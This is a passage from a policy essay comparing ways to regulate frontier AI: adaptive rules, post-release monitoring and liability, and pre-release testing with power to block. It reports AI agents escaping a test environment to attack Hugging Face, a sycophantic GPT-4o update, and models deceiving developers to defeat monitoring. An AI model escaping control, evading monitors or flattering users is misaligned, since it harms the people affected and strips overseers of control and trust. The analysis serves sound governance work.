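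Winter and Bullock's argument against precaution is weaker. A strict precautionary principle would ban any activity until someone proved it safe, which would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Its defenders reply that human extinction would be infinitely bad, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that research would continue in authoritarian countries, so restraint in democracies might not reduce the danger. They also say that AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. With potentially infinite stakes on both sides, the calculation gives no answer, so they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

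The rule of thumb is reasonable for most inventions. But people could correct their mistakes with every technology in that record, and they might not be able to with superintelligence. The record is therefore poor evidence about what would happen after a mistake they couldn't correct.

Winter and Bullock also argue that their measures could pass, while a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres had no realistic chance in the near future. That argument is somewhat weaker now than it was in April 2026. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that the Democrats won large majorities in the midterm elections, and that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67, along with 290 in the House,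 so the modest measures still have better odds for now.

### What to build now

The first step is to collect information from developers. Under the Biden administration, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. Winter and Bullock want to revive something like it, then add audits of whether companies' safety plans are adequate and whether the companies follow them.

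They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. A bipartisan federal bill would protect anyone who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law, which matters because there are few AI laws.

Under the rest of the programme, governments would hire more AI experts than they currently need, and might keep a reserve corps of industry specialists for emergencies. They would help companies protect model weights from foreign spies, since a government can't control the use of a stolen model. Where rules were necessary, agencies would define terms such as "frontier model" and update them, and some duties would take effect only when a specified trigger occurred. Congress would leave state AI laws in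 place until it had something to replace them with. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium that, in its original form, would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

The proposal is "radical" because of its budget. Winter and Bullock say governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on it, and that even a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure would be acceptable. If a measure costs C and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit B, it is worth funding whenever B is more than twenty times C. If B is judged on the scale of the industrial revolution, almost any measure meets that condition.

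The calculation leaves out the chance that a government will misuse its new capacity. Winter and Bullock discuss the objection that regulators with new tools will look for reasons to use them. They reply that reporting duties and better hiring are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should oversee the agencies. They also deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, partly because of how the US government had treated Anthropic in a contract dispute. Their caution is understandable, but they acknowledge that the classic catastrophes, such as loss of control, call above all for quick and decisive executive action. They therefore decline to expand the powers that governments would most need in those cases.

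A reader commenting on Bullock's article notes that deciding to use the capacity to act is harder than deciding to build it. The recommendations by Institute for Progress writers, published on Noahpinion, include a threshold for automated AI research that would settle part of the second decision in advance. They also set five tests for any preparation, including that it be worth having even if the danger never materialises and that it not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. But choosing a threshold in advance is itself a prediction, and advocates of regulating step by step distrust predictions.

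### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) shows what step-by-step regulation might look like in a statute. One of its principles is to build institutions that can experiment, take in new evidence and update their standards. OpenAI has an interest in the result, since it would be among the first companies the law applied to.

The main institution would be CAISI, the federal AI standards centre. Congress would make it permanent and fund it, and its director would report to a cabinet-level official. The centre would be able to hire faster and would have access to classified computers. It would take on new duties gradually, each with the staff and money to carry it out.

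Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test what each model could do and how well its safeguards worked, then recommend changes. It could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to go ahead, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

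Tests tied to releases would miss much of what happens inside a company, so OpenAI also proposes two recurring checks. An independent auditor would check each year whether a large developer was following its own safety framework. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the technology itself, including powerful models used internally, security, and the company's own monitoring. Their early priority would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI says that there are already early signs of this and that policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. Developers would share their measurements with CAISI, which would develop common methods and advise the government on whether safeguards were keeping up.

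With this system in place, Congress would override state laws aimed at the same risks. OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism" because Congress would adopt and extend rules that states such as California, New York and Illinois worked out first. Federal policy in the autumn still relied on voluntary measures. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes an October agreement between the White House and several leading companies as a path towards self-regulation.

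Ball would have asked for even less from the government. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (February 2026), he takes seriously both the possibility that automated AI research will merely speed up the release of new models and the possibility that it will lead to something like superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He still opposes safety standards for now, because he doubts that officials could design any that improved on what companies already do, and thinks they would more likely make things worse. More advanced AI will also change what standards can achieve and what people want from them.

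Ball does want somebody to check the companies' claims, and compares them to a Walmart that had to publish its accounts but never had to let an auditor see the books. Financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, according to a calculation he had OpenAI's Codex do. Without auditors, people argue online to settle whether a laboratory has kept to its safety policy, as they did when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex that month. According to SmarterX, he later proposed that government-certified auditors check each company against its own published framework. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

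His scepticism about officials is fair given their record, but a company that promises little in its own plan will easily pass an audit against that plan.

### What nobody has built yet

Sixteen days after OpenAI published its blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, released a provision-by-provision critique with the same title. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) takes the proposals at face value and examines what they would need to work, much of which does not exist. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and even tests for dangerous cyber and biological abilities lack a common method. OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although its proposed rules on evaluation and whistleblowing depend on the term. Such definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022,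 and four years later the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

Khan argues that an "adaptive" institution also has discretion. A body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology, usually the companies. CAISI would develop its methods with developers and rely on numbers they supplied. Whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement in effect decides what counts as dangerous, whatever the wording of the statute. CAISI would also have to recruit from the companies, because few other people have the expertise, and OpenAI proposes no rules on conflicts of interest.

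The deadline makes matters worse because the model is released if CAISI misses it, so the system is weakest when CAISI has the most work. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a limited extension instead. Publishing the test results and holding companies liable afterwards might be enough for most harms, but not for a catastrophe, which a court can't undo.

Overriding state law also raises a timing problem. Congress can override a state statute in a day, but the federal replacement needs measurements and trained assessors that will take years to produce. In between, nothing would bind the companies. This is a realistic danger, because the White House has already shown interest in overriding state law without replacing it. Its four-page policy framework of March 2026 would override state laws on frontier risks and replace them with "essentially nothing", in the judgement of thezvi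 in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*.

### How far the reply goes

A defender of step-by-step regulation can accept most of this. OpenAI puts pre-emption after the federal framework, and Winter and Bullock argue even more firmly that Congress should decide on a federal approach before displacing state rules. The gap Khan describes would come from taking these steps in the wrong order. Congress could avoid it by writing the law so that state rules lapse only once CAISI has published working methods and begun using them.

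Missing measurements are a problem for every serious proposal, including those that would let an agency refuse a release, which is a good reason to fund CAISI now. But the proposals differ on what should happen until those measurements exist. OpenAI's plan would allow a model to go on sale before anybody can evaluate it properly, while a stricter law could block its release until somebody can evaluate it.

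Regulatory capture is a harder objection to answer. Khan recommends the standard safeguards of American administrative law: public notice of proposed changes, time for comments, and stated reasons. CAISI should publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say over their content. Khan also asks why the government shouldn't assess the models itself, since there are only about five frontier developers and a publicly paid assessor doesn't depend on them for fees. These fixes are sensible, but a regulator that must consult before each revision will be slower than one that doesn't have to, and Winter and Bullock acknowledge that flexibility and democratic legitimacy often conflict. Defenders can claim at most that slow but honest revision is better than leaving a rule unrevised.

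### Three conditions for learning by correction

Khan's remark about catastrophes goes deeper than the drafting of one blueprint, because the whole approach depends on being able to put mistakes right. Suppose that something goes wrong at a particular moment. People need some time to notice it (call this n), officials or the company need more time to decide what to do (d), and the remedy takes time to work (r). If the damage becomes irreversible after time T, then correction succeeds only if

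n + d + r < T

Smog met this requirement comfortably. People could see it, dirty air clears once the exhaust stops, and governments could order manufacturers to change their engines. This took decades and many people suffered, but T was long enough for regulation to work despite the delay. A boiler explosion does irreversible harm to people nearby, but it is impossible to miss, and it leaves the rest of the railway intact and engineers able to build better boilers.

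The inequality implies three conditions for regulating by trial and error. The first is that failures have to be visible, because otherwise n has no limit. The OECD's 2021 recommendation applies a limited version of this condition by endorsing non-binding approaches only where governments can monitor the outcomes. A superintelligent system could make the condition much harder to meet if its mistakes looked like good work to the people checking it.

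Regulators also have to learn of failures while they can still be corrected. Just Security notes that nobody can withdraw published weights, so for models released that way the deadline is the moment of release. For a system kept on its developer's servers, the deadline depends on how fast the system can do damage and whether people can still switch it off.

Finally, someone must have both the authority and the capacity to make the correction. An agency that has authority without capacity can demand a test but has nobody to run it. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could have enough expertise to recognise a dangerous model but no power to stop its release.

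All three conditions have held often enough for cars, medicines and aircraft to make adaptive regulation a respectable tradition. Whether they would hold for superintelligence is an open question, and the process fails if any one of them does not. Most of what Winter and Bullock propose would make two of them more likely to hold. Reports, audits and whistleblowers make failures easier to see, and hiring gives the government people who can respond. Much less of the programme would lengthen T. Protecting the weights helps, because a company with the only copy of a dangerous model can withhold it. But how quickly a failure does its damage depends mainly on the AI and on how much people have let it control.

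## The case for monitoring, recall and liability after release

Carmakers and drug companies regularly sell products with faults that no test caught, and governments deal with many of these faults afterwards. Somebody notices the injuries, the maker or an agency traces them to a cause, the maker fixes or recalls the product, and the victims sue. Some influential people in American technology think this system can handle advanced AI too, with few or no new laws. Their case depends on how well companies can monitor and correct a model in use.

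### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring starts with records. A company that hosts its own model can store what users type, what the model replies, and which version replied. If the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, the company can also log the commands it runs and the files it changes. There is too much of this for people to read, so automated classifiers, usually smaller models trained to recognise particular problems, scan the traffic and flag a small share for people to check.

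Many problems come to light through complaints from users, researchers or victims. One example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which more than 1,200 AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment. According to an article in the National Law Review, the developer noticed only after one of the targets began tracking the attack.

The company then has to work out what caused the problem. A harmful answer might come from the model's training, the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before every conversation), another firm's app built on the model, or a user who tried hard to get it. Engineers try to reproduce the fault, then change one component at a time. Because a model can respond differently to the same input, they may need hundreds of attempts to tell whether a new version is worse than the old one. Harm in the outside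 world is harder to trace, since a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it.

News of the fault usually goes from engineers to safety staff and executives, and then perhaps to customers and a regulator. The company normally decides what to do. The National Law Review article suggests borrowing a rule from finance, where brokers must name the people who supervise their automated systems. An AI company would authorize a senior person to pause a system and write down in advance when staff must bring a problem to human reviewers. This would be cheap and sensible, although the person would still work for a company that loses money during a pause.

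When a hosted model proves faulty, the company can suspend an account, tighten its filters, rewrite the system prompt, cut off a tool such as web access, or limit the model to vetted customers. More drastically, it can restore the previous version or withdraw the model. Most of these steps take minutes or hours, while retraining a model to remove the fault can take weeks. Someone then has to check that the remedy worked, and monitoring continues.

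### What companies must report

A company can go through this cycle without telling anyone outside the company. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report the worst incidents.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. In the EU, duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine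 them a year later.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights, or from loss of control; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches |
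| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (an appropriate authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour notice) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services (an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
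| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American definitions are narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Deception is the only category of reportable incident that doesn't require anybody to have been harmed, but that category excludes tests designed to provoke deception and applies only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The European code fits such an event better, because a serious cybersecurity breach can count even if nobody is injured.

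Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state's shorter deadline begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident. Both deadlines therefore depend on the developer noticing signs of an incident.

Both states' laws also apply before release, requiring large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But neither law lets officials order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, whereas the Commission can require a developer to restrict or recall one. California's fines are also small, with a maximum for one violation of less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue, because they apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

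California's SB 53 includes some adaptive regulation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", although only the legislature can change them. New York has given its financial regulator broad power to write further rules.

Incident reports are confidential in both states, apart from yearly anonymised summaries. This may make companies more candid, but other developers learn about a failure late and in little detail. Asma Shora, writing in the Hindustan Times, argues that companies should disclose serious near misses, as happens in aviation, and undergo audits they can't cut off.

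### Waymo on the freeway

The cycle worked fairly well on California's freeways in 2026, though it took more than one attempt. In April and May, Alphabet's driverless Waymo taxis repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo paused freeway rides and in June recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. Its recall report described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars returned to the freeways in July.

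The repair was not good enough. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. A video of the encounter spread quickly.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day, including in states where the DMV has no authority (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said an incident on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The ban will last until the company shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

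The ban came only six days after the first November incident. The failures happened on public roads in front of police officers and people with phones, and the cars were easy to identify as Waymo's. Waymo runs the whole fleet, so it could stop every freeway ride with a single decision. The DMV could act without going to court because Waymo needs a DMV permit. It could also remove freeways from that permit while leaving the taxis on city streets, and having this narrower option makes it easier for an agency to act early.

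Officials could also judge the size of the problem. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, while the crash rate per mile was falling. A regulator who saw only the accident count might have banned a technology that was getting safer.

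The failed repair is probably the most important part of this case. After Waymo paused, recalled its cars and returned, the cars made similar mistakes again, and regulators still had time to step in. A construction worker could have died in the meantime, which no recall could have put right. But this kind of failure wouldn't spread beyond a few cars and the people near them, so the DMV could act before the damage grew. A model working inside its developer's data centre has no equivalent of the highway patrol around it, and it may be able to do far more damage than a car.

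### The flattering chatbot

A general-purpose model went through this cycle faster in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and within days users were posting conversations in which it praised terrible business ideas and applauded people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI first changed the system prompt. On 28 April, three days after finishing the release, it began restoring the previous version without an order from any regulator. The rollback took about 24 hours.

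OpenAI then published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong. The model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on the release measured flattery, so it went ahead. OpenAI had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

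This is good evidence for monitoring after release, since users found in a weekend what OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI corrected the fault quickly because it was obvious, and because the company still had the old version and hosted the model itself. If the new model had been only slightly more flattering than the old one, the fault might well have gone unnoticed for months.

Withdrawing a model also gets harder once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

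### The argument from liability

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles in September 2026 that lawmakers should regulate products instead of AI itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* quotes him as saying, "We don't need any new laws." He expects market forces to be enough, and thinks a company that isn't confident in its product should hold it back.

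Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang doesn't think AI companies should get away with dangerous experiments. If they truly can't contain their models during testing, he told the New York Times, "we have to shut the labs down". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports that he pointed to possible civil and criminal liability and wanted the authorities to apply the many existing laws.

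David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until May 2026 and still a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, makes a similar case. He prefers product liability to a government approval system, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. He added that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably, so giving up some power for reliability was good business after the Hugging Face episode.

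Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has defended a more general version of this view for over a decade under the name "permissionless innovation". He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default. He thinks courts, consumer protection law and agencies' existing recall powers can deal with most of the harm, and that legislatures should add rules only where these leave a real gap. He also argues that making companies ask permission first delays useful products and protects large firms from newcomers.

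The economic argument for liability is strong. A developer knows more about its model than any official does. If it has to pay for the harm the model causes, it has a reason to keep spending on safety until another dollar of precaution would save less than a dollar in expected damages. The government doesn't have to predict which harms will matter. Even if Victorian authorities were wrong to worry that steam trains would suffocate passengers, the families of people killed by exploding boilers could still have sued. Courts also adapt old principles to new facts case by case, so liability is a kind of adaptive regulation.

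Competition can work faster than a court. The ChatGPT episode partly supports Huang and Sacks on this point, since OpenAI reversed its update within days to satisfy its users. But the wish to please users had also helped cause the fault. Competition also does little for people or companies that haven't bought the product, which was Hugging Face's position with OpenAI.

Europe's new product liability rules, which Constantin contrasts with Sacks's position, will make suing easier from 9 December 2026. They cover software and impose strict liability, so an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under the rules, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

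### When no company could pay

Liability gives a company the right incentive only if the company can pay for the damage. Suppose that a developer is worth $500 billion and that its model has a small chance each year of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. Some precaution would cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points, say from 0.2% to 0.1%. For society the precaution is worth

0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

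However large the disaster, though, the developer can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth. To its shareholders the precaution is worth

0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year

If the precaution costs $2 billion, it is worth taking for society but not for the shareholders, a conflict economists call the judgment-proof problem. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue. Even for smaller disasters, a company has less incentive to take precautions if victims can't prove which model hurt them or if executives underestimate the risk.

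One common proposal is to require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that stood to lose billions would inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more if they were poor. The United States has a somewhat similar system for nuclear plants, whose operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. But the total is around $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid for anything beyond that. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and there are none from superintelligence. Insurance could make developers more careful to prevent a wide range of ordinary accidents, but it would not cover the largest ones.

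The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a cleverer remedy in 2024, which is to make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. Suppose that an AI system does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion disaster. A court would award the $10 million to the victims and add punitive damages for the risk:

0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion

The developer can afford to pay $1 billion but not $10 trillion, so only the smaller bill works as a threat. If courts consistently ordered such payments, developers would have a reason to prevent large disasters as well as small ones.

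The 1 in 10,000 probability is hard to establish. A jury would have to choose a number, and experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by factors of a hundred or more. American law would also need to change, or at least be interpreted more broadly. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they are a hundred times the compensation, although the Court has sometimes let juries consider harm that could have happened.

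Heavy damages for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because doing so protects them from some penalties. A workable scheme for AI would probably need two features that closely resemble regulation: much harsher penalties for concealment than for the near miss itself, and someone with enough access to detect concealment.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that companies need legal duties before anything goes wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit the pace of AI development. These duties would help where liability can't, because they would apply even when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay. They could also strengthen liability for ordinary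 harm, since American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence or even proof of negligence.

Sacks suspects the companies' proposals are an attempt to capture their regulator. He says the companies can slow down whenever they like without asking for a law. Any one company can, but if it slows down alone it will fall behind its rivals, and because of the judgment-proof problem it has too little reason to accept that.

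### The states against OpenAI

Lawsuits in American courts are now testing how far existing law reaches. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts, without waiting for federal AI rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it could reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it had introduced protections for young users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

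Consumer law is well suited to the states' claims because there are identifiable victims, a product on sale, and public statements to compare with the product's behaviour. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that can reinforce dangerous beliefs. This is a milder form of the fault that OpenAI corrected in April 2025. If the allegation is right, pressure from users and competition got the flagrant version fixed within days, but the subtler one remained for the courts to consider a year and a half later.

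California's suit, filed on 16 November, is a harder test because it concerns models in development. It alleges that OpenAI built and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that harms a whole community. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

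Huang and Sacks can fairly cite this case as an example of existing law being applied to AI. California didn't need a new AI statute to sue, and it can ask for more than money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments.

The suit also shows how slow litigation is. While the DMV restricted Waymo six days after the first November incident, California sued OpenAI almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. No court has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law, and it has kept developing models with whatever safeguards it has chosen.

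The fines may also be too small to deter anyone. California wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. A court could count violations in other ways that produce a much larger total, and giving up profits could cost OpenAI far more. But because the figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself, its use in the complaint may discourage other companies from reporting similar incidents.

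If the states win, judges will have to do a regulator's job without a regulator's technical staff. A court that orders OpenAI to secure its testing environments must decide what counts as secure and check whether the company has complied. According to Geo News, the states suing in October also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. A state judge would then have to decide whether a self-improving AI was aligned, and no test yet exists that could settle that.

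## The case for testing before release with power to block

Lawsuits and recalls come after a product has hurt someone, but governments require some technologies to be approved before they are used or sold. In the United States, no airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design, and no company may sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it. Some leaders of AI companies want a similar check on the most capable models, because they think certain failures would do too much harm for society to wait and learn from them.

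People can correct a mistake in time only if n + d + r < T, where n + d + r is the time they need to correct it and T is the time before the damage becomes irreversible. Testing before release lets people look for faults before T begins, but this works only for harm that begins with release.

### Why Anthropic changed its position

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic first asked for much less. In 2023 and 2024 the company already thought that future AI might help people make biological weapons or might itself threaten humanity. But nobody knew what form these risks would take or how to test for them, so a law written then would probably have created pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei writes that when a company sets requirements for future models in advance,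 the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out.

Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois under which developers would publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators could then use that evidence to write stricter rules. This is adaptive regulation much as Winter and Bullock describe it. Amodei now thinks there is enough evidence to justify stricter rules, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He expects that biological risks may come soon and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously may follow soon after.

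Mythos was strong evidence about hacking, but Amodei used it to support binding rules on several other risks that had only been forecast. The attack on Hugging Face the following month provided some of the missing evidence, since it involved AI agents that had escaped their developer's control.

Anthropic's CEO based his proposal on aviation regulation because aircraft, like cars and drugs, are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Frontier models would have to undergo testing and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A public agency or government-licensed private bodies could do the testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington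 block unsafe models*, reported that by September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give the government power to block unsafe models.

### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) gives the details in a framework published alongside the essay. The framework applies to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, the threshold the EU also uses. It covers only those that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

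Every six months, a developer would publish a report on the risks from all its models, including any substantially riskier ones it used only internally. Under Anthropic's standard, someone who reads the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. The developer would also publish test results when it released a model that was materially more capable or had materially weaker safeguards. It would have to report a critical safety incident to the government within 15 days of discovering it or learning facts that gave it reason to believe one had occurred.

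Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models, question staff, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator. It suggests the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, perhaps paying them from a common industry fund.

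Anthropic is less certain about how the government should stop a dangerous model, and offers options instead of a single design. In the main one, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

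The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could forbid the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk, or make it ask a court for every remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, a temporary order could take effect immediately and expire unless a court upheld it.

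Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner stays on the ground until the FAA certifies it, while under the framework a model can go on sale unless someone stops it. The outside evaluator doesn't have to finish before each release. And if lawmakers adopted the limit on the agency's discretion, officials who thought a model was dangerous couldn't act on that ground when both the developer and a qualified evaluator disagreed.

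Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated in Congress in October, seems narrower still. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research isn't on that list, so a model that was harmless in itself but very good at designing its successor might pass. This may be the most important omission for superintelligence. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing bill in the House.

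Several parts of the framework are adaptive. An agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and might add a threshold based on what models can do, since training a dangerous model may become cheaper. Risk reports could become more frequent if progress sped up. The annual review comes close to planned adaptation as McCray and colleagues define it, because the required reports would supply new facts. Governments could also start with light enforcement and strengthen it as models became more capable and evaluators more experienced. The framework sets no date or trigger for that decision, even though the power to block matters more than the annual review.

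### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, made a different proposal in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. (He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs the laboratory, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) He would model an AI oversight body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

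At first, companies would voluntarily give this body access to new models up to 30 days before release. Once its tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. This final stage is closer to aviation than to Anthropic's framework, because a model that hadn't passed would stay off the market without an official having to go to court.

Hassabis would also cover any model whose scores on a set of benchmarks made it frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or its developer's revenue and spending. This would include a dangerous model trained cheaply by a small company, which Anthropic's thresholds would miss. The standards body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. In a serious situation, it could coordinate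 a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

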